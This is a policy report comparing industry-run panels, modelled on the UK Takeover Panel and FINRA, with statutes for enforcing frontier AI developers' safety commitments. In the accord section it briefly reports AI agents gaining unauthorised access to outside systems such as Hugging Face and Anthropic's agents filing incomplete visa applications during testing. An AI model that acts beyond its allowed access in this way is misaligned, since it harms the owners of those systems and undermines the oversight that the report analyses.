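# Self-regulatory panels and statutes as ways to enforce frontier AI safety commitments

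## Safety commitments and the two ways to enforce them

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test its models, which safeguards it will keep, what it will disclose, or when it will withhold a model. This report covers promises by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law that regulates these companies sets its own threshold for which developers it applies to. The report focuses on catastrophic harms from chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

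Companies made most of these promises voluntarily, and usually nobody has the power to make a company keep them. There are two main ways to enforce them. An industry can set up a body that rules on its members' conduct while a release can still be changed, much as the UK Takeover Panel rules on takeovers while the bid is still running. Or a legislature can write the duties into a statute, which officials and courts then enforce.

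### Three kinds of promise

A company can make commitments on its own, usually through a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The frameworks are meant to keep risk at an acceptable level. The developer decides what level is acceptable, whether a given model exceeds it, and when to rewrite the document.

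Companies also make joint promises to governments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which center on safety frameworks. Each company promised to publish a framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the model's risks below thresholds the company itself had set. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, class these commitments as voluntary measures, which carry no penalty for a company that ignores them.

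The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is newer and much shorter, at one page. It is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, broke into outside computer systems. In the best-known incident, in July, many agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

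Under the accord, each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. The first layer is internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and it makes sure that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any that do not. Third, the company brings in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company remedies any problems.

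This is ordinary corporate risk management, as the National Law Review observes, and banks and listed companies have used versions of it for years. But every layer is either inside the company or under contract to it. The internal team and the outside auditor also check only whether the controls operate as intended. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own framework, from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework would contain the risk if the company followed it perfectly. The accord's auditors conduct a compliance review, so a company with weak controls would pass if those controls worked as designed.

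The accord has no penalty, and no federal agency supervises compliance with it. It names no auditors and sets no standards for their qualifications, independence or methods, so a company may choose and pay its own. It does not require audits to be published. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor reports a serious problem, so a release could still go ahead. As signed, the accord had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which also notes that no enforcement mechanism was announced.

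### What has followed the accord

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter by the middle of the month. At its first meeting, the group also asked the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton told CNBC that the group had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord.

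The force, however, only advises. It has 120 days to send recommendations to the President, which gives it a deadline of 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to press reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, one question in its charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

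Clayton has used stronger language than the accord's text would support. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) covers an interview in which he said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". As an example, he cited Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies patch their systems. This was real pressure and may well have worked, but it came after the incident and was not based on a rule that Anthropic or its competitors could have read in advance.

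The commitments gained deadlines on 3 December, when task force members met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have had an independent board committee meet and review compliance with the accord. A Brazilian account of the same statement, TNOnline's *EUA*, adds that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and stressed the need to develop standards for the audits.

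The commitments now have the deadlines they lacked, and somebody may write the missing audit standards. There is still no penalty and no enforcer. Under the December statement, a committee of each company's own board judges whether that company has complied. None of the deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so there is no record yet of anyone meeting or missing one.

### What becomes of a promise that nobody enforces

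Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on documents that Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

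A serious argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, in which case the pause would set the developer back badly and make nobody safer. But this is also a good reason to want outside enforcement. If each company's restraint depends on what the others do, one company's promise does little until something holds all of them to it. How the change was made also matters as much as what changed. Because Anthropic had set the only rule itself, it could make the change without breaking a rule or needing anyone's consent.

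Wang and colleagues took a wider view, studying an earlier set of promises: eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House collected from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. These included attacking one's own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the White House text, then searched what each company had published for proof that it had met each one. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

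The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results; the company scores they list fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which, according to Wang and colleagues, the market rewards anyway.

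A zero means that the search found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't establish that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Scores can also be too high. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either, and Meta got its point for protecting children even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study was published in August 2025 but covers evidence only up to 31 December 2024, so it describes how companies treated the 2023 commitments until then, not how the signatories behave in 2026.

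Even with these caveats, the 2023 commitments had a design fault because they included no mechanism for monitoring them. As a result, a team of researchers who read hundreds of documents two years later could not establish which companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the particular kind of company and allow the public to verify them. The 2026 accord is somewhat better suited to its signatories, since there are only six, but it is no easier to verify because it imposes no duty to publish.

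The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Self-regulation may explain part of this gap, since the Forum publishes technical guidance meant partly to help with such commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers, and all six were in the first group to sign in July 2023, so the Forum may have attracted companies that already took safety seriously.

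Political theorists require more than a promise for accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test from the scholar Mark Bovens that has three conditions. Outsiders must be able to observe the company's conduct, the company must have to justify that conduct to a competent body, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The 2023 commitments provided patchy observation and met neither of the other two conditions. Rost compares six governance arrangements for AI and rates the institutional design of voluntary laboratory commitments as the weakest, though the ratings are those of a single analyst. He includes the commitments because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

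### Who decides, when, with what power, and who can appeal

A self-regulatory panel is a body that an industry sets up and largely staffs to decide whether members have kept the industry's rules. In a statutory regime, legislation sets the duties, public officials enforce them and courts decide disputes. An external evaluator tests a model or audits a developer and reports what it finds, but does not issue a ruling. The table compares all three in their pure forms because people often confuse evaluators with panels.

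| | Self-regulatory panel | Statutory regime | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The panel, made up largely of people from the industry | Officials, then courts | The company, after reading the report |
| When | During the process, while the company can still change course | Often after a breach; before release if the law requires approval | Whenever the contract provides: yearly, after an event, or ad hoc |
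| With what power | Whatever its members have agreed to accept, such as censure or exclusion | Fines, and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something, backed by penalties for contempt) | None beyond the report |
| Who can appeal | The parties, usually to an appeal body within the panel; then judicial review | The parties, to the courts | Nobody, since there is no ruling |

A panel is attractive mainly because it can rule while its decision can still affect the outcome of the regulated event, such as a takeover bid or a model release. A fine imposed two years after a dangerous model's release may deter the next developer, but it does not recall the model, especially if anyone has downloaded a copy. Statutes can also allow early intervention. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before they go on sale and can withdraw its authorisation later, and Rost rates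 its accountability as strong partly for that reason.

Courts always have some role in both models. In judicial review, a court examines whether a decision-maker acted lawfully and does not decide the matter afresh. Deference is the weight the court gives to the decision-maker's view in place of its own. With little deference, a panel's quick ruling becomes the first stage of a slow lawsuit. This encourages tactical litigation, in which a company sues to cause delay or gain leverage over a rival, whatever the merits of the case.

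An external evaluator avoids these problems because it has no power over the company. Homewood and colleagues set out three options a company might choose from when a reviewer finds that it has broken its own safety framework: carry on regardless, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even in the most thorough arrangement they suggest, the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas, and is reviewed every 12 months. A developer that releases several models a year would release some of them between reviews.

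Such reviews are still worth having. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields indicating that staff perform better when they expect an audit, and employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Published results also give competitors evidence that a rival is keeping its safeguards, which matters a good deal once developers make their own caution conditional on each other's. But reviews are costly and create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later exploited it to access data held by the bank Capital One. A review that mistakenly finds no problems might also do harm by creating a false sense of security.

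A panel would need evaluators to supply the facts for its rulings on whether a model is safe to release. But an agreement can provide for evaluators without having a panel, as the accord of 2026 does.

### Mixed schemes

Most real schemes combine the two models. The most common American mixture is the supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body with compulsory membership whose rules and decisions a government agency can approve, change or overturn. Several 2026 proposals for an industry-run AI regulator draw on the example of FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SROs are supervised partly because the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, allows a private body to regulate others only if the government keeps real control over it.

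A mixed system can also start with a statute. Legislation can require companies to hire private auditors, as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 does in American finance. It can also offer a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet a stated condition, such as certification by an approved body. State and EU laws on frontier AI make some of developers' earlier voluntary promises legally binding. A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences if it misleads people. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices.

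The White House accord may come to combine self-regulation with statute. Its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Clayton has cited the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as precedents. Proposals circulating in Congress would require incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. On 4 December 2026, however, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill, or on whether federal rules should displace state rules.

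## How the UK Takeover Panel rules while a bid is in progress

The Takeover Panel regulates bids for British companies whose shares trade, or recently traded, on a UK market. Banks and investors in London's financial district set it up in the late 1960s, and it had no statutory powers until 2006. Its rulebook, the Takeover Code, consists of six General Principles, 38 Rules and nine Appendices, according to the Panel. The Code mainly protects shareholders in the target, the company that receives a bid. It aims to ensure that they are all treated equally and that they, not the directors, decide whether to sell.

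The Takeover Panel's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists flexibility, certainty and speed as the system's essential characteristics. The parties should know how the rules apply to them early enough to act, and tactical litigation should not delay a bid until shareholders lose their chance to decide on it.

### One contested bid

Once a company is publicly named as a possible bidder for another, it has 28 days to either announce a firm intention to make an offer or say that it will not. This deadline is known as "put up or shut up". If the company says it will not make an offer, the Takeover Code generally bars it from bidding for six months. The Panel can extend the 28 days if the target asks.

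The deadline became automatic in 2011, after the hostile takeover of Cadbury by Kraft, an American food company. Until then, a company could say it was considering a bid without committing itself, which put the target under pressure for a long time, as IR Impact's *Takeover Panel aims to pull the plug on virtual bids* (2011) explained. A target that wanted a deadline had to ask the Panel to set one.

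The bidder in this example announces a firm offer. The target's directors respond by arranging to sell the division that the bidder most wants. The Code forbids directors to frustrate a bid in this way without their shareholders' consent, so the bidder's bankers telephone the Executive, the staff who do the Panel's day-to-day work. The Executive hears both sides and rules. It might order the directors to stop the sale, require more disclosure from the bidder, or take no action.

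The Panel usually rules quickly. Armour and Skeel (2006), in *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why?*, report that a telephone call settles many questions. They quote a historian of the Panel who wrote in 1980 that when the Panel's Executive needed time to consider a difficult point, people thought "in terms of hours rather than days".

If the directors lose, they can ask the Hearings Committee to review the ruling. The committee needs at least five members to sit and can meet at short notice. A party that loses there can appeal to the Takeover Appeal Board, which is independent of the Panel. The bid timetable keeps running during these reviews unless the Panel grants more time. Under the rules that Armour and Skeel describe, a bidder had to make its formal offer within 28 days of announcing a firm intention to bid (separate from the "put up or shut up" deadline). The offer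 could normally stay open for no more than 60 days unless enough shareholders had accepted it. A bidder that failed had to wait 12 months before trying again. The Panel has since changed parts of this timetable, but a bid still runs to fixed deadlines, so neither side gains much from a long argument about procedure.

The Panel normally prohibits a target's board from starting a lawsuit that could frustrate a takeover bid, whatever the merits of the claim, unless shareholders approve. It applied this rule to the mining company Consolidated Gold Fields in 1989. It is more lenient when a target complains to a competition authority, because of the public interest in competition. The courts can review the Panel's decisions, but they have said they would normally let a decision stand and give guidance only for future cases.

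The Panel also tries to settle questions before anyone breaks a rule. It encourages parties to consult it early, and anyone unsure whether a plan complies with the Code has a duty to ask. In 2024, it publicly censured Andrew Blurton, a former finance director, for failing to ask.

### How rarely parties appeal

Bidders announced 61 firm offers in the year to March 2024, worth about £28.5 billion in total. There were 57 the following year, according to Hamilton in *The Takeover Panel 2024 / 2025 Annual Report and Accounts are published*. These figures understate the Executive's workload, since it also deals with many possible bids that never become public. In 2023–24, it handled 47 requests to waive the mandatory offer rule, which requires anyone who acquires 30% of a company's votes to offer to buy everyone else's shares.

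Very few of these matters go beyond the Executive. Only two cases came before the Hearings Committee in 2023–24, and its chair dismissed one of them without a hearing. In 2024–25, the committee did not meet to hear any cases, according to Mondaq's *Takeover Panel Hearings Committee Chair rejects appeal against Panel Executive ruling*. The parties may accept the Executive's rulings because they are good. But their advisers also expect to deal with the same officials on their next bid, which could discourage them from appealing even when they have a decent case.

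A 2025 dispute gives an idea of how long a review takes. Some shareholders in Third Point Investors Limited, an investment company, argued that a series of planned transactions would oblige its manager, Third Point LLC, to make a mandatory offer for the company. The Executive disagreed on 13 August, as the Takeover Panel's published ruling records, and the shareholders asked for a review. The committee's chair turned down the request on 1 September, according to *Takeover Panel rules Third Point not obliged to make mandatory offer* (2025). The review ended without a hearing, 19 days after the original ruling, because the chair can refuse to convene the committee if an appeal has no prospect of success.

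The case that the chair dismissed in 2023–24 concerned who may complain. The American company CoStar was bidding for OnTheMarket, a British property website, and a man who had written open letters against the bid alleged that the offer broke the Code. The chair rejected his argument and held that the man had no standing to ask for a hearing, since he owned shares in neither company and the deal would not directly affect him. Limiting who can ask for a hearing helps to keep a bid moving. An AI panel's rule on who may complain would matter a great deal, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm are neither developers nor customers.

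### Who staffs the Panel and who pays

The Executive's staff are permanent employees and secondees on loan from banks, law firms and other organisations. In September 2024, it had six secondees, three from banks and three from law firms. The Director General, who runs it, is usually an investment banker. The Takeover Panel (2026) announced that Derek Shakespeare of Deutsche Bank would take over for two years from 1 August 2026. Secondees know current practice and return to their firms with a good understanding of how the Panel thinks. But they may find it hard to be tough on an industry to which they will soon return.

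The Panel has a chair, deputy chairs and up to 20 other members whom it appoints, plus ten whom financial and business institutions choose, including the Association of British Insurers, the Investment Association and the Confederation of British Industry. One committee writes the Code and another hears disputes, and nobody who has ever served on the first may sit on the second. The committee that hears disputes also draws members from outside finance, who in 2024 included Lord Monks, a former leader of Britain's trade union federation.

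Most of the Panel's money comes from charges on formal offer documents and a levy on share trades above £10,000. The levy rose from £1 to £1.50 per trade in December 2024. The Panel does not charge for guidance, so cost doesn't deter anyone from asking a question. It also doesn't depend much on any single company's fees, whereas an auditor under the White House accord depends on the developer that hires it. But the Panel's income fluctuates with the market. It fell from £15.0 million in 2021–22 to £11.4 million the following year, when the Panel spent £13.5 million, excluding the cost of one exceptional case.

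### How it enforced rulings without a statute

For almost four decades, the Panel had no legal power to make anyone obey it. It could censure an offender in private or in public, which mattered in a small business community where people depended on their reputations. Offenders also risked exclusion from the market. Armour and Skeel mention exclusion from the London Stock Exchange and, as the most effective sanction against foreign investors, withdrawing professional advisers' authorisation to act in London. Even a bidder that was indifferent to the Panel's opinion could not easily run a bid if every reputable bank refused to help.

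In the modern form of this sanction, "cold-shouldering", the Panel publishes a statement that a person is not likely to comply with the Code. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Statement on Takeover Panel ‘Cold-Shouldering’* explains that FCA-regulated firms are then barred from acting for that person on any transaction under the Code. The sanction therefore now relies on a statutory regulator, which can punish a firm that breaks the boycott. The Panel seldom uses it. BCLP's *Takeover Panel sanctions* counts the 2024 order in the MWB case as only the fifth.

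The Panel cannot rule on a breach in real time if those responsible hide it, as the MWB Group case shows. In January 2010, managers of MWB, a property and hotels company, and people working with them secretly raised their combined holding from just under 30% of the votes to more than 50%. They should have offered to buy out the other shareholders at 40 pence a share, but they hid the purchases behind offshore companies and misled the Panel's Executive throughout its investigation. The Hearings Committee did not hear the case until October 2023, five years after the company was dissolved.

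The Panel normally orders an offender to make the offer it should have made, but the company no longer existed, so the Panel ordered three of the managers to pay compensation of up to about £33 million plus interest. It also cold-shouldered ten people for between one and five years. The case cost £7.1 million over two years, about half of what the Panel ordinarily spends in a single year. A panel can rule within hours only if the parties tell it what they are doing. This is a serious problem for AI because a developer knows far more about its unreleased models than anyone outside the company.

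### What the Companies Act 2006 added

The Panel acquired its legal powers because of a European directive on takeover bids, which was adopted in April 2004 and had to be part of national law by 20 May 2006 (Takeover Panel, *PCP 2005/5*, 2005). The British government could have replaced the Panel with a public regulator, but it gave the Panel a basis in statute instead. According to Armour and Skeel, the government expressly intended to preserve the Panel's way of working.

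Part 28 of the Companies Act 2006 gives the Panel power to make rules and makes its rulings binding, subject to review by the Hearings Committee and appeal to an independent tribunal, both of which the Panel must provide for. The Panel can demand documents and information, order compensation for breaches of certain rules, and ask a court to enforce its rulings, as it did against David King, a former chairman of Rangers football club.

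Other provisions are meant to keep disputes out of court. They steer parties through the Panel's own appeals before they go to a judge, and they create no new right to sue for breaking the Code. A breach does not void a completed deal, so a losing bidder has little to gain by looking for breaches afterwards. Parliament thus put the state's authority behind the Panel but left people from the industry to run it. No government agency has to approve the Code's rules, whereas the SEC must approve most of FINRA's.

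### Enforcing promises about the future

The Panel also deals with companies that make a public promise and later go back on it, a problem similar to that of enforcing safety commitments. During its bid for Cadbury, Kraft said it expected to keep open a factory near Bristol that Cadbury had planned to close. Soon after winning, Kraft announced that the factory would close. The Panel publicly criticised Kraft and later tightened the rules.

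A bidder must now say what it intends to do with the target's business. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Takeover Panel update on its expectations* (2024), the Panel asks for a schedule of every such statement in the offer document and checks the bidder's conduct against it, partly by reading the press. After 12 months, or another period the bidder has specified, the bidder must publicly confirm that it has done what it said. If it changes its mind before then, it has to consult the Panel and announce the change. The Panel also said in May 2024 that vague statements are unacceptable, so a bidder cannot, for example, say only that it will review the business once the takeover is complete.

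The same procedure could work for safety frameworks with fairly few changes. A panel could list each developer's promises, require specific wording, and make the developer confirm every year that it had kept them. The 2023 White House commitments had no such procedure. The Panel's rule would have required Anthropic to consult an outside body before dropping its pledge to pause, but would not have stopped it from doing so, because a company may change its intentions.

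### Why London has a panel and Delaware has judges

In the United States, the main disputes over hostile bids go to Delaware's courts, because many large companies are incorporated there. A bidder that thinks the target's directors are blocking it unfairly sues them for breaching their duties to shareholders. Delaware's judges are quick for a court and often rule before a deal is complete, but they review what directors have already done, and a case takes weeks or months. When the software company Oracle bid for its rival PeopleSoft in 2003, PeopleSoft sued and then persuaded the Justice Department to challenge the deal. It took Oracle 18 months to win. Litigation over hostile bids, which is common in the United States, is very rare in Britain.

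The rules also differ. Directors in Delaware may use strong defences such as a "poison pill", which makes a bid prohibitively expensive by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply. Britain's ban on frustrating a bid rules out such defences. Armour and Skeel argue that these differences follow from who makes the rules. In their account, the British Code favours shareholders because large investors and their bankers shaped it, while company managers had little say. Judges can develop the law only through the cases that reach them, which favours the side that is better organised and funded for litigation. In takeover disputes, that is usually the directors.

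The more common explanation is that American states compete to attract companies, and managers choose the state whose law suits them. Armour and Skeel reply that English judges made similarly manager-friendly law before the Code existed, even though they faced no such competition. This is good evidence for their view, but a comparison of two countries cannot rule out every other cause. They also admit that research does not settle whether the British rules are better for the economy. They are more confident that the British procedure is faster, cheaper and more certain.

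The Panel grew out of a set of voluntary principles. In the winter of 1958–59, the directors of British Aluminium rejected one bidder and agreed to sell a third of the company to another without telling their shareholders. The public outcry led the Bank of England to ask City trade groups for a code of conduct, at least partly for fear that Parliament would otherwise legislate. The groups published their principles in the autumn of 1959. The principles were popular, but nobody was responsible for interpreting or enforcing them, and a bitter fight over Metal Industries exposed this weakness in 1967. The City responded by creating the Code and the Panel.

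Nothing similar developed on Wall Street. The British government had left London's financial institutions room to regulate themselves, but American laws passed before and during the 1930s had limited the power of financial institutions, put the SEC in charge of the markets, and barred the New York Stock Exchange from regulating many of the matters that London's institutions handled themselves.

The White House accord of 2026 is at roughly the stage the City had reached in 1959, with agreed principles and nobody to rule on them. If Armour and Skeel are right, it matters a lot who makes those rulings. Investors, who stood to lose from bad conduct, had a large share in writing the Takeover Panel's rules, although the Panel is often described as self-regulation. The companies that make and receive bids did not design it for their own convenience. If AI developers wrote the rules and staffed the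 panel by themselves, the result would be more like a takeover code written by company directors, and it would probably favour developers.

A panel can also change its rules quickly. When investors began using derivatives to gain influence over shares without disclosing it, the Panel consulted on the problem in 2005 and had new rules in force by May 2006. American regulators had not yet begun to write a rule when Armour and Skeel finished their article. AI developers' methods change faster than those of investment banks, so changing rules quickly might matter even more for AI.

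### Applying the model to a model release

The City designed the Panel for takeovers, and Armour and Skeel wrote about company law, so the comparison with AI is an analogy. The Panel worked partly because the same firms took part in bid after bid, bidders needed advisers who depended on access to the market, each bid was short and had a clear end, and the stakes were commercial.

Frontier developers release new models often, so they would come before a panel repeatedly. A company that expects to need a quick and sensible ruling next month has a reason to accept an unwelcome one today. But there are very few of these companies. The Takeover Panel can borrow staff from many banks and law firms, most of which have no interest in the bid being considered. If an AI panel used staff on loan from half a dozen developers, they would be ruling on a direct competitor's product. They might delay it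 to help their employer, or go easy on it in the hope of similar treatment later. The panel could appoint academics, former employees and external evaluators instead, but it would lose some up-to-date knowledge of how the laboratories work.

The threat of losing advisers would be harder to reproduce, because a developer can release a model without hiring an adviser, whereas a bidder needs a bank. The nearest substitutes are the companies that supply computing power, but some of these are developers themselves or have invested in one. Google, for instance, runs its models in its own data centres. An agreement among competitors to refuse service to another company could also break antitrust law. Without a legal duty like the one that binds FCA-regulated firms, a panel's sanctions might be little more than criticism and expulsion. An AI panel would therefore probably need government backing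 much sooner after its creation than the Takeover Panel did.

A panel could rule on a model's release, which has a launch date, but the risks do not start or stop on that date. Anthropic's agents submitted their incomplete visa applications during testing, so a panel that looked only at releases would have missed them. Developers also keep updating their models and safeguards after launch. A panel would therefore have to define several points at which a developer must come to it, such as the start of a large training run, first use inside the company, release to customers and publication of the model's weights.

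How fast a panel can rule also depends on the question. It is sometimes hard to establish whether somebody controls 30% of a company's votes, but the rule is clear and the evidence is mostly in documents. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires experiments, and experts may disagree about the results. A panel could rule in hours on whether a developer had run the tests that its framework requires, but not on whether those tests were good enough, unless evaluators had already assessed them.

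Takeovers differ from AI most in the consequences of a wrong decision. A shareholder who misses out on an offer loses money, and the Panel can order compensation, as it did for MWB's shareholders 14 years later. Compensation is a poor remedy for a pandemic or a large cyberattack. The Panel leaves the commercial merits of a bid to shareholders and wider questions of public interest, including national security, to the government. An AI panel with the same division of labour would rule on whether developers had followed their agreed rules, and public officials would still have to decide how much risk to the public those rules may allow.

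## Proposals for an industry-run regulator of frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for most of the 2026 proposals, is a private non-profit body. Like the Takeover Panel, it draws on the industry for money and expertise, but the SEC can reject its rules and reverse its decisions.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

A broker cannot do business without joining FINRA. As Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, stock exchanges also regulate themselves under the SEC, but a company can choose which exchange to list on. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

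FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. For example, FINRA filed a change to its rules on underwriting terms in January 2026, and the SEC (2026) issued an order on it on 23 April. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative.

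FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm or an individual, order them to compensate customers, suspend them, or permanently bar them from the industry. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026) describes a recent example of how this works. FINRA found that a firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without good reason to believe it knew who the customers were. More than 50 customers had submitted a photograph of a landscape instead of an identity document. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, but accepted the $4.2 million fine and agreed to fix its checks. Many of the failings dated from a period of rapid growth that ended in September 2023, three years before the fine.

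FINRA's enforcement comes after the event, as it does under most statutes, and is far slower than telephoning the Takeover Panel for a ruling. A straight copy of FINRA would therefore not give AI a regulator that rules while a model is still in development. The proposals for AI have to add this by requiring or encouraging tests before release.

FINRA's advantage over a voluntary panel is that brokers cannot leave it without losing their business. A developer that dislikes a voluntary panel's ruling can resign and keep releasing models. Legislation also allows rival brokers to agree on standards through FINRA without breaking antitrust law, and the SEC can step in if self-regulation works badly. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of market trading that FINRA and the exchanges run together. According to National Law Review's *Letting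 the CAT in*, the SEC concluded that divided control among 29 owners had made the system hard to administer.

### What the proposals of 2026 contain

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, suggested in April 2026 that Congress create a similar body for frontier AI. He argues mainly that a developer that takes more care than its rivals loses customers and perhaps investors, and that a standard binding every developer would remove this disadvantage. His example is Anthropic, which dropped its pledge to pause.

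The idea gained support after the government began to intervene case by case. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, a second article in which he revises his design.

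In the same month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and linked to Thomas's first article. On 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a "Standards Body" similar to FINRA. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a comparable plan inside the government (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

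OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, instead of relying on a private body. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted somebody outside the company to test frontier models before release.

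| | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory above thresholds such as computing power, revenue and research spending | Compulsory for developers of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train; the supervisor updates the threshold | Developers of frontier models; 10^26 operations at first, then a test of capabilities | Developers whose models pass set scores on benchmarks | Not public |
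| Board | One seat per member, plus independent directors | Elected industry members, outnumbered by independents by two or three | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no stated proportion | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not public |
| Funding | Fees from developers | A levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
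| Before release | Extra tests for models with high scores on danger benchmarks; poor results can block release | Every model must pass safety tests, even for use only inside the company | Developer attests that it followed its own framework; yearly audits | Voluntary review first, then a compulsory pass for the US market | Some vetting of models; kind of test unclear |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating | Extra tests and monitoring from the SRO; large fines and suspension from the supervisor | None listed | No penalties listed; a model that failed a compulsory test could not enter the US market | Not public |
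| Supervisor | A new agency | An expanded CAISI within the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal oversight, agency not named | SEC |

Google's plan is the weakest on testing. At first, FARO would not test models. Developers would promise before each major release that they had followed their own published frameworks, and independent auditors would check once a year whether they had, but not whether the frameworks were adequate. Companies could correct problems before an auditor finished its report, which would then go confidentially to FARO. Google has decent reasons for secrecy, since a report might reveal security flaws, but the public would learn little more than it does under the White House accord. Google plans to add audits against common technical standards later. It is also somewhat unclear how binding the plan would be. The white paper compares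 FARO with bodies whose rules bind their members, but Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary".

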